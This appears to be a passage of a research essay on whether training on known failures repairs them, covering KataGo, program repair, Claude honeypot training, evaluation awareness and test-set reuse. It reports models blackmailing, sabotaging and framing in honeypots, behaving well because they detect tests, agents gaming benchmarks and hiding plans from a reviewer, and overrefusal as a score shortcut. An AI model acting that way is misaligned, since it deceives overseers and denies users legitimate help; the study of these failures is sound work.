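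People can also find the gaps by hand. Pelrine studied the bigger ring that beat the May 2024 version and used it against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the two studies, records that he succeeded on his third attempt. An earlier variant had taken him more than 20 attempts against a KataGo using only 512 visits.

How much the objection matters depends on who supplies the inputs. A spam filter faces people who keep trying until something gets through, so testing it against a retrained attacker is close to normal use. For a stop-sign detector, the better test is a set of new foggy photographs taken without knowledge of the model's mistakes. The KataGo experiments don't show how a repair would do on that kind of test, but experiments in two other fields do.

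### Program repair

Software engineers met the same problem before they tried to repair neural networks. An automated repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It tries small edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until it finds a version that passes every test. Such a tool can "fix" a crash by deleting the feature that crashed, if no test uses that feature.

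For years, researchers judged program repair tools by whether the repaired program passed the same tests that had guided the repair. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used small programs written by students on an introductory course. Each exercise came with two independent sets of tests. The researchers gave one set to the repair tool and kept the other back to judge the result.

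The two tools studied, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, were unlikely to increase the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the tests guiding the repair covered more of the program's behaviour.

No opponent was adapting to anything here. The held-out tests existed before the patches did, and the patches failed them anyway. Smith and colleagues also compared the tools with the students, who could see test results while they worked. The students' own fixes overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. This is the closest of these results to the worry in Note 32 of the AMLAS guidance. (The students were beginners, though, and professional developers may well do better.)

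### A repair that broke more than it fixed

In KataGo and in program repair, the known failures at least went away. A recent experiment on a tool for studying language models shows that even known failures can remain.

A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space, called features, correspond to something recognisable. One becomes active at the word "perpetuate" and its relatives, for instance. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that activates a given direction, so that people can see what the direction stands for. It usually succeeded, but for 11.6% of 1,998 features, none of its eight attempts activated the feature.

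The model was trained on these failures in three ways. The first used real text that activates the failing features. The second sorted the failures into types and trained the model on only some of the types. The third added "replay", which mixes in features the model already handled well.

| Training data | Features fixed | Features broken | Share failing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the failing features | 26 | 304 | 25.5% |
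| Selected types of failure | 21 | 581 | 39.6% |
| Selected types, with replay | 19 | 417 | 31.5% |

The problem is clearest in the second attempt, where the failure rate rose after training in all three groups of features. It rose from 87.7% to 90.8% on the 195 features used for training, from 89.8% to 98.0% on 49 features of types not used in training, and from 0.9% to 32.3% on the remaining 1,754 features, almost all of which had worked before.

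The model did not learn to handle even the features in its training data, so this is not a case of memorised samples. It probably lacked the information it needed. Text that activates the failing features does exist, and when a general-purpose language model received 16 examples of such text for each feature, it activated 95% of the features in a comparable test, against 89% for the specialised model. Many of the failing features respond to a position in a structure, such as a place in a table or a template, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues think that the direction alone does not convey that structure.

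The damage to working features is a separate problem and may be partly due to the training method. The model had gained its original skill through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for activating the feature, whereas the repairs trained it to imitate given texts. A test set of only old failures would have missed nearly all of the damage, because most of it was to features that had never failed before.

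### From one bad image to a described scenario

The most encouraging experiment concerns car detection. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for describing traffic scenes. A short Scenic program might specify a badly parked car, for example, and leave its exact position, angle and colour to chance. The computer generates as many scenes as needed from this description, and a simulator turns them into images. Because the computer placed every car, it can label the images correctly without human help.

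Fremont and colleagues worked with SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images, and with scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They started with one image that the network got wrong and wrote a Scenic program that reproduced it. They then varied one aspect of the scene at a time to see which ones the failure depended on. After working out the cause, they wrote a more general scenario around it and replaced part of the training data with images drawn from that scenario. With a training set of the same size, the retrained network did better on the original test set.

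They compared this with ordinary augmentation, in which developers add cropped, mirrored, blurred or otherwise altered copies of an existing image. Augmenting the failing image made the network's detections less precise than before, probably because the copies differ in their pixels but all show the same car in the same place, so a network can get them right by learning that one scene.

The higher score on the original test set is encouraging, but it measures performance on typical road images, not on the failure class. Fremont and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter in another experiment. The network did markedly worse on images in which one car partly hides another, so they wrote a scenario for such overlaps and raised their share of the training data. The network then did much better on overlapping cars and no worse on the original data. However, the training images and the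 overlap tests both came from a description that the same people had written, so both would miss any kind of overlap in real traffic that they didn't think of.

### Why the detector improved and KataGo did not

The number of samples does not explain the difference. KataGo could play as many practice games as its trainers were willing to pay for, while the detector's repair started from one image.

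Variety in the training examples explains more. An attacker that has found a winning shape tends to repeat it. The one that beat the December 2023 KataGo built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, so thousands of games against it may contain little more than one example. Scenic varies a car's position, angle and surroundings independently, which makes it much harder for a network to succeed with a memorised scene or a shortcut. Smith and colleagues found that wider test coverage gives better patches, which also suggests that variety helps. But KataGo also had a fair amount of variety, since most of its nine rounds introduced a new kind of ring, and the ninth attacker still found a weakness. Either KataGo saw too few kinds, or its way of learning does not pick up what they have in common.

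Fremont and colleagues also had a description of the failure class that they could sample from. Go players can describe the ring in a sentence, but Wu trained KataGo on hand-written positions and positions from known attacks, not on samples drawn from a description of all rings. A description does not always help, since sorting the failures into types did not improve the text-writing model. It can help only if the model's input contains what the description refers to. KataGo meets that condition because a Go board shows the whole ring.

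The two systems were also tested differently. Nobody reports training an attacker against the repaired car detector, and if someone had, the detector might look no better than KataGo. Fremont and colleagues connected Scenic to VerifAI, a tool that uses the results of earlier simulations to steer later ones towards failures, so such a search is possible. Conversely, KataGo might look largely repaired if its testers drew rings at random from a fixed description instead of letting an attacker choose them.

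These explanations can't be told apart here, because the detector had the varied samples, the written description and the milder test all at once. Go would be a good setting for separating them, since researchers could train one copy of KataGo on games against known attackers and another on rings generated from a description, then test both on freshly generated rings and against newly trained attackers. None of these teams has run this experiment.

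## Training language models on scenarios that resemble their safety tests

When a safety test catches a language model behaving badly, its developers face the same choice as the team with the foggy stop signs. They can write more scenarios like those in the test and train the model on good responses to them. Anthropic tried this on Claude, its family of language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour in the test almost disappeared, but a wider assessment of the model's behaviour showed no such improvement.

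### The test and its look-alikes

The test gives a model a job in an invented organisation, a strong goal, and an unethical way to reach that goal. Researchers call this a honeypot. In one version, the model's goal is to serve American interests and its task is to read and answer email. The model learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Other versions let the model sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over blackmail, sabotage and framing.

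Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in safety training, most of which, for that generation of models, consisted of chats with a user and had no examples of a model acting on its own with software tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one sabotage scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

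The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to those in the safety test. In one, an AI that inspects damaged boat propellers is being compared with a rival system to decide which will handle all repairs in the region, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers collected responses to these scenarios, used a language model to remove those that gave in to the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Its misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%, although every training example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test.

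Better responses made a bigger difference. For the next datasets, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. They removed the instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 saw only the responses, which now tended to reason about ethics instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. The best of these datasets cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

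| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, plain refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, refusals that reason about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### A low score and a fault that remains

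The fall from 22% to 1% shows real but limited generalisation, not just memorisation, because the test scenarios were similar to the training scenarios but not the same. How much of the failure class the training repaired depends on how the class is defined. If it is defined as blackmail, sabotage and framing in honeypots like these, the training repaired nearly all of it. But Kutasov and colleagues regard the test as a sample of a much broader fault, and they expected training on similar scenarios to reduce the tested behaviour without correcting that fault.

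They checked this with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one AI model plays users and invents situations to test another model for many kinds of misbehaviour. They assessed the original Sonnet 4, models trained on the smaller and larger sets of look-alikes, and a model trained on the advice in the last row of the table. Training on look-alikes had almost eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypot test but did not reduce it in this wider assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

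This is why Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train on scenarios that resemble the test. Before the training, Anthropic could tell from the 22% rate that something was wrong with the model in general. Afterwards the rate was 1%, although much the same thing was still wrong. Both objections to training on known failures therefore applied, because the repair was poor and the test could no longer measure it.

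### Advice in place of look-alikes

In the advice data, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only discusses it. The model has no tools, no goal of its own and no opportunity for blackmail. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid complains that attackers exploit the time staff take to approve defensive measures, and asks how far automated systems should be allowed to act without approval. The model declines to name a figure, asks what went wrong when an automated measure once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it is easy to reverse. Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot test as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

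Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last one, it rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the misbehaviour rate in the test rose from about 1% to 19%, which was no better than the result of training on plain refusals in look-alike scenarios.

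The advice and the look-alikes differ both in their scenarios and in how Claude wrote the responses, which complicates the comparison in the wider assessment. The advice may have generalised better because its responses were better, rather than because its scenarios were unlike the test. Look-alikes with equally careful responses might have done well too.

Keeping the training data unlike the test has another benefit, which doesn't depend on that question. The advice data contains no honeypots, so for a model trained on it the honeypot test is still out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training data. A score of 1% on the test then counts as evidence that the model learned something general. (It would count for more if the researchers had not also used the test to compare many data sets, since choosing a model by its score on a test wears the test out as well.)

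Training data that resembled the test even less also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written with the honeypots in mind. In one experiment, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement from such documents.

### What happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5

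Anthropic had by then trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled its safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's account of the model's abilities and risks, published at its release, reports that the model took a deceptive action in only two of about 52,000 runs of an expanded set of honeypots.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, however, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training scenarios. Anthropic did not train those later models on scenarios resembling the safety tests, but they also differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so the comparison adds only a little support to the experiments on Sonnet 4.

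Sonnet 4.5 also produced remarks that it was probably in a test much more often than earlier models did. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version, found such remarks in 16.6% of runs, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When asked directly whether a situation was a test, the model was no more accurate than its predecessors. So the change seems to be in how readily the idea comes up without prompting.

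A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse in real use. This would be an example of the conditional policies described earlier, with the model's behaviour depending on signs of a test. Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's low rate of deception.

Anthropic's researchers investigated this by altering the model's internal representations. They recorded the model's internal state after a sentence saying it was being tested, and again after one saying it was talking with a user. The difference between the two states gives a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". They found fourteen such directions by this and other methods, and suppressed them one at a time while the model worked through 100 honeypots very similar to its training scenarios.

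Without intervention, the model mentioned a test in more than 80% of these scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made these mentions much less frequent. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so general disruption is unlikely to be the cause. In one scenario, the model had refused to delete incriminating files and had not mentioned a test. Suppressing one of the directions made it delete them, which suggests that awareness of a test can influence a model even when its output doesn't mention one.

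Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios. The 8% to 9% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is the highest of fourteen results, each from only 100 scenarios, and is probably an overestimate, so it is weak evidence that most of the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 on these honeypots depended on evaluation awareness. The effect was smaller on other honeypots. In 50 research-sabotage scenarios, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. In the financial-crime scenarios, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour stayed at zero. Evaluation awareness therefore explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests, and how much depends on the test.

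### Whether look-alikes cause evaluation awareness

These experiments show that awareness affects behaviour in tests, but not that training on scenarios that resemble the tests caused the awareness, for which the evidence is weaker.

Some of the model's awareness of being tested comes from its training. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 also remarked on being tested during its training runs, mainly in high-stakes scenarios where it acted on its own. One response began, "This is a test of whether I will: Falsify financial documents". Features for fake or suspicious content also became more active on honeypots during training, but changed very little on ordinary documents. Anthropic says it does not fully know where the awareness came from, but expects a connection with its safety training, which it had extended to behaviour similar to what it tests.

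The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, allows a rough check. Anthropic states in the system card that it never trained this model on honeypots and instead used data in which users bring ethical problems to the model. An early version mentioned tests unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but these remarks became more frequent during training, and the final model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that this was partly due to another part of the training, which taught the model to consider why a user might be asking something, since the user is sometimes plausibly testing it.

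However, the effect of this awareness on behaviour did change. When Anthropic suppressed similar directions in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose slightly in the blackmail scenarios and not at all in the sabotage and framing scenarios. Anthropic judges the effect to be noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two sets of experiments used somewhat different directions and tests.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary posted on the day of the model's release, offers the tentative explanation that Opus 4.5 may rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to do the right thing. It also notes that Anthropic may have removed more than the honeypots from training to reduce evaluation awareness. A clean experiment would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one would see honeypots. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 is a poor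 substitute, since they differ in size and in much of their training.

Training on scenarios that resemble safety tests is therefore a plausible but unestablished cause of evaluation awareness, and it cannot be the only one. Awareness has continued to grow, and in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model talks about being tested significantly more than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

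The commentary advises against training on artificial honeypots if one also tests with them. This advice holds regardless of the link to test awareness, because Kutasov and colleagues found that such training weakens the test anyway. Awareness makes the problem worse, as Anthropic soon discovered. It withheld the full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5, the other model it had trained on look-alikes. In a passage of the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the test consisted of many variants of only three core scenarios, that the model often remarked on being tested in all three, and that the results were not a reliable guide to real situations. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer treated these honeypots as its main evidence on such risks.

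### Ten faults, each with a hidden benchmark

Training against safety tests can work much better than this. The best example is the experiment mentioned at the beginning, in which AI agents devised further training for language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives its full design and results.

The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, a team of five agents tried to improve results on three to five visible benchmarks. An agent could see the benchmarks' names and its own scores, but not the test questions. It proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

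The scoring discourages narrow fixes. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third has an ordinary average of 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gets nowhere by exploiting the peculiarities of one benchmark.

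A further benchmark for each fault remained hidden. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the computer's operating system kept its data out of their reach. Chen and colleagues chose it to involve the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks but different material. It could differ in three ways:

- **New scenario.** The hidden test uses unseen cases from the same source. For power-seeking, it consisted of text-adventure games that the agents' methods had not been scored on.
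- **New domain.** The hidden test comes from a different data set. For hallucination, in which a model makes claims that its source does not support, it asked whether summaries were consistent with the original texts.
- **New format.** The hidden test changes the form of the task. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing, it required the model to work as an agent with tools.

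For the stop-sign detector, a new scenario would be foggy photographs of other signs from the same collection, a new domain would be photographs from another country and camera, and a new format might be live video from a moving car. New scenarios are enough to expose memorised examples, but exposing a shortcut such as the grey poles requires a new domain. A new format shows whether good behaviour depends on how the task is presented.

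In these terms, the models Anthropic trained on look-alike scenarios passed a test on new scenarios but failed a broader one. Only two of the ten hidden benchmarks in the automated study, those for power-seeking and privacy, were limited to new scenarios. The other eight used a new domain, and two of those also used a new format.

For all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the methods they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents new situations, talks with the model under test for one, three or five turns, and looks for the fault. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

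Better visible scores did not always mean better behaviour in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception, ranging from nearly the worst to the best on the visible benchmarks. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. The method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, worse than no training, although it had slightly raised the visible score. A method near the middle scored 5.4 and the top method 5.7, a difference too small to rank them. For prompt injection, too, nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. With only four methods audited for each fault, this is only a hint, but it suggests that the last gains on a visible benchmark may barely improve behaviour in an audit.

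The result for all ten faults is limited because the hidden benchmarks deliberately share a mechanism with the visible ones, so a model that stops lying under pressure may still lie when instructed to. The repairs also seem to have made models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions. Scores for this fell on all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 percentage points on five of them, although Chen and colleagues could not distinguish these drops from chance.

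### What one benchmark teaches

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method made the model worse on a second prompt-injection benchmark (−11.9% of the gap closed) and hardly changed it on a third (2.0%), neither of which was used in the search.

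A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark, and a typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on one, 24% on another and 79% on the third. Each team's winning method was then tested on three unseen benchmarks. Its average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's on a scale from 0 to 1, with a higher score on one benchmark and lower scores on the other two.

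Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusals closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted. The worst of the rejected methods left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Refusing more is a shortcut in the sense described earlier, because "refuse" is the right answer to every question on a benchmark made up of harmful requests. A test without harmless requests can't detect excessive refusal.

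Nobody in these experiments trained on the test questions, and the rules forbade the agents from using any benchmark data. Aiming for a higher score was still enough to produce a narrow repair. When the agents had to score well on several different benchmarks, the same kind of search produced repairs that generalised.

A monitor checked all 1,601 methods the agents proposed and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three visible scores for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Copying the test's format is close to what Anthropic had done with look-alike honeypots,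 but none of the ten attempts here reached the top three, though ten is a small sample.

### When direct training makes sense

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like examples sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. If a known form of words gets a model to explain how to build a weapon, developers can produce thousands of variations, train the model to refuse them, and check the repair on new variations. This failure class is small and easy to sample, so the fault is unlikely to persist unnoticed.

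The jailbreak experiments show where training on scenarios that resemble the tests stops being safe. A fix may completely stop one family of jailbreaks and do nothing against the others. Developers can then fairly report that they have fixed that family, but not that the model resists jailbreaks in general. Anthropic's honeypots raised the same problem because they were meant to represent a much wider range of situations than they contained. It may not be obvious in advance how narrow a fault is, but developers can find out by testing on something further from the training data.

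Training aimed at one test can also repair broad faults, provided that another test is withheld. An early trial on a much larger model shows how easily developers can lose that safeguard. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 devise extra training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. About 2,400 examples brought it to 65% on their measure of alignment, against 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to remark on being tested, which guards against one of the problems with Sonnet 4.5. But the measure was a Petri audit, and Sonnet 5 was optimising against it, whereas the agents in the main study had never trained for the audit. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence of a general repair than the small models' audit results, even though it concerns a far more capable system.

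## How repeated testing makes a withheld data set unreliable

Suppose a verification team tests a stop-sign detector on 1,000 withheld images and tells the developers only the percentage it got right. The developers never see an image or a list of errors, but each score still gives them a little information about the images. If they repeat the test many times and let each score influence the next model, the scores can end up well above the true accuracy.

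### The margin of error for one model and for a thousand

A detector's true accuracy is the share it would get right in an endless supply of similar images. Its score on 1,000 images differs from this because the sample is partly a matter of luck. If the developers settled on the detector without any information about those images, Hoeffding's bound limits how far off the score is likely to be:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n),

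where n is the number of images. To get the margin of error at 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043.

The score is therefore probably within 4.3 percentage points of the truth. (The bound holds whatever the true accuracy is, which makes it cautious. For a detector that is nearly always right, the real margin is narrower.)

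Testing more models gives luck more chances. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about jelly beans and acne: anyone who tests enough colours will find one that passes the usual statistical test. The standard correction assumes the worst, that the chances of a misleading score simply add up. For k models, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k e^(−2ε²n).

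For 1,000 models, ε rises to √(ln(2,000/0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.073, or 7.3 points. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, a million models would raise ε to just 9.4 points.

This correction is small, but it covers only models that the developers chose in advance. Once the first model's score affects the second model's design, the second model depends on the test images and the formula no longer applies to it. For questions with two possible answers, the worst-case error then grows in proportion to √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) starts from this known result.

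### A hundred random guessers

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces an error of this size. In the stop-sign example, a developer submits 100 detectors that guess at random whether an image contains a sign. Each detector always gives the same answer for the same image and has a true accuracy of 50%. On 1,000 images, their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so about half score slightly above 50%.

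The developer keeps the detectors in that upper half, which on average are right on 51.3% of these particular images. The final model takes a majority vote among them. Because each of the 50 detectors is right slightly more than half the time, the vote is right more often than any one of them, and it scores about 57%. The developer can also use the lower half by reversing their answers, since a detector that was right 49% of the time is then right 51% of the time. With all 100 detectors voting, the score is about 60%.

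The vote is right 50% of the time on new images, because the developer has learned something about the answers for one set of 1,000 images but nothing about stop signs.

The full version of the attack gains roughly √(k/n)/π when k is well below n. For n = 1,000, the table compares this gain with the margin of error for models chosen in advance.

| Number of models scored | Margin of error if chosen in advance | Gain from the majority vote |
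|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |

Picking the best of the 100 guessers would give a score of about 54%, well within the 6.4-point margin. The vote exceeds that margin because its design depends on all the earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt tried the simpler version of the attack on a simulated machine-learning contest of the kind run by the company Kaggle. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data during the contest and uses the rest for the final ranking. With 4,000 answers behind the public scores, the attack produced a strongly inflated public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. Rounding the scores helps only if the steps are larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers behind the public scores. For 4,000 answers that is 1.6 percentage points, much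 coarser than the five decimal places Kaggle was using.

An honest developer's ordinary working habits can have an effect similar to submitting random guesses. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 withheld ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes, none connected to the right answer. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the answer in the training data, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the withheld data, and combined the 500 strongest into one model.

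The analyst used the same withheld data to check each attribute and then to measure the finished model. The model scored over 63% on that data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the withheld data. ("Holdout" is another word for a withheld data set.) It works as follows:

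1. Whoever runs the test sets a threshold, for example 4 points, and a budget, which is the number of times the algorithm may disclose a score on the withheld data. The algorithm adds a small random amount to the threshold.
2. A developer submits a model, and the algorithm computes its score on both the training data and the withheld data.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, give or take some fresh random noise, the developer gets back the training score.
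4. If they differ by more, the developer gets the withheld score with random noise added. The budget falls by one, and the algorithm draws new noise for the threshold.
5. Once the budget is used up, the developer gets no more answers.

In step 3 the developer already knows the training score, so they learn only that the model has not badly overfitted, which is a single yes-or-no fact. The noise limits what they can learn from the other answers. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. Here, test examples take the place of people. If no single example has much influence on the answers, a developer can't use them to fit a model to particular examples.

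Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, as the threshold would suggest. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes did have a weak connection to the answer, and the analyst still found a good model, so Thresholdout had not hidden the real pattern along with the false ones.

The mathematical guarantee allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the withheld set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But for 1,000 questions, with answers accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence and a budget of ten disclosures, the theorem requires about 70 million withheld examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the values required by the proof are not meant for direct use, and their own simulations worked with 10,000 examples. With so few examples, the evidence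 that Thresholdout works is experimental rather than mathematical.

Thresholdout uses some of its budget whenever the two scores differ, whatever the reason. If the withheld verification images are mostly foggy and the training images mostly clear, nearly every model will do worse on the withheld set, and the budget will soon run out even if no one has overfitted. The theorem doesn't require the comparison score to come from training data, so it could come from a separate set of foggy images collected for internal testing.

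### Medical models tested again and again

Makers of medical software have a strong reason to reuse test data. *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning* (Borfitz, 2019) reports a 2019 conference talk by Alexej Gossmann of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Gossmann explained that high-quality medical data with known right answers is scarce and that collecting more can be unethical. He also described Thresholdout as "randomization in a tricky way".

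In simulations published in 2021, Gossmann and colleagues measured models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to *ThresholdoutAUC*, the code that the FDA's imaging and software division (DIDSR) released with the study, each run put five common types of model through 30 rounds of changes. After each round, a program tested the candidates on the same data and kept the one with the highest AUC.

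The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the AUC measured on the small test set rose substantially above the models' true AUC as the rounds went on. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made each reported value more uncertain, though DIDSR calls the increase mild. The study also included experiments in which models had to detect bleeding inside the skull from real head scans.

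If a model's performance is close to the pass mark, even mild added noise can turn a pass into a failure, or the reverse. A larger test set would reduce this effect, but developers reuse small sets because they lack larger ones.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) look for methods that work with less data. They consider the extreme case in which the developer learns only whether the tester has approved a change to the model. The developer learns very little from one such verdict, but more from a series of them. After the first verdict the developer has two possible next models, one for each answer. After the second there are four. Over ten rounds there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 models that the developer might submit, although only ten of them are tested.

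Any plan the developer follows fixes all 1,023 possible models before testing begins, so the formula for models chosen in advance applies again. With 1,000 examples, the margin of error is 7.3 points, the same as for 1,000 unrelated models. It rises to about 11 points after 30 verdicts. If testing stops at the first approval, each new round can only follow an unbroken run of refusals, so ten rounds involve only ten possible models and the margin is 5.5 points.

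Such a cautious correction will also reject many good changes. Feng and colleagues recover some of them by using the fact that successive versions of a model tend to make similar mistakes. They also divide the accepted risk of approving a bad change, say 5% overall, among the planned tests, and when a change is approved, they pass its share on to the tests that follow. In their simulations, these methods kept the risk within the limit and approved substantially more good changes than earlier methods did.

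### Little sign of trouble on ImageNet and Kaggle

Adaptive reuse is not always as harmful as in these simulations, or the best-known benchmarks in machine learning would have become useless years ago. Researchers put test sets on the internet even though statistical theory called for withholding them. More than 15,000 papers report results on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and researchers have tuned models against the larger ImageNet collection for years.

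In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets to match the old ones and check whether models had adapted to the old images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. Newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so if adaptation explained their success, they should have lost their lead on the new ones. Another team's new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also showed no overfitting.

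The models' accuracy figures held up less well than their ranking. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes Recht's distinction between adaptive and contextual overfitting, which helps explain this. Adaptive overfitting happens when people look at the test set too often, and it would show up on a new sample drawn in exactly the same way. Contextual overfitting happens when the new data differs from the old. New ImageNet images, however carefully chosen, can be slightly harder than the old ones, which would lower every model's score even if nobody had overused the test.

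Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, compared public and final scores across many Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of serious overfitting, even though competitors had used the public scores repeatedly. Blum and Hardt had found the same in a contest about photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. Differences between public and final scores were no larger than chance would produce.

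One explanation is that models resemble each other. If two detectors disagree on only 5% of images, the gap between their scores on a 1,000-image test varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. For two random guessers, which disagree on half the images, it is 2.2 points. Testing many similar models therefore creates far fewer opportunities for one to score well by chance than testing the same number of unrelated models.

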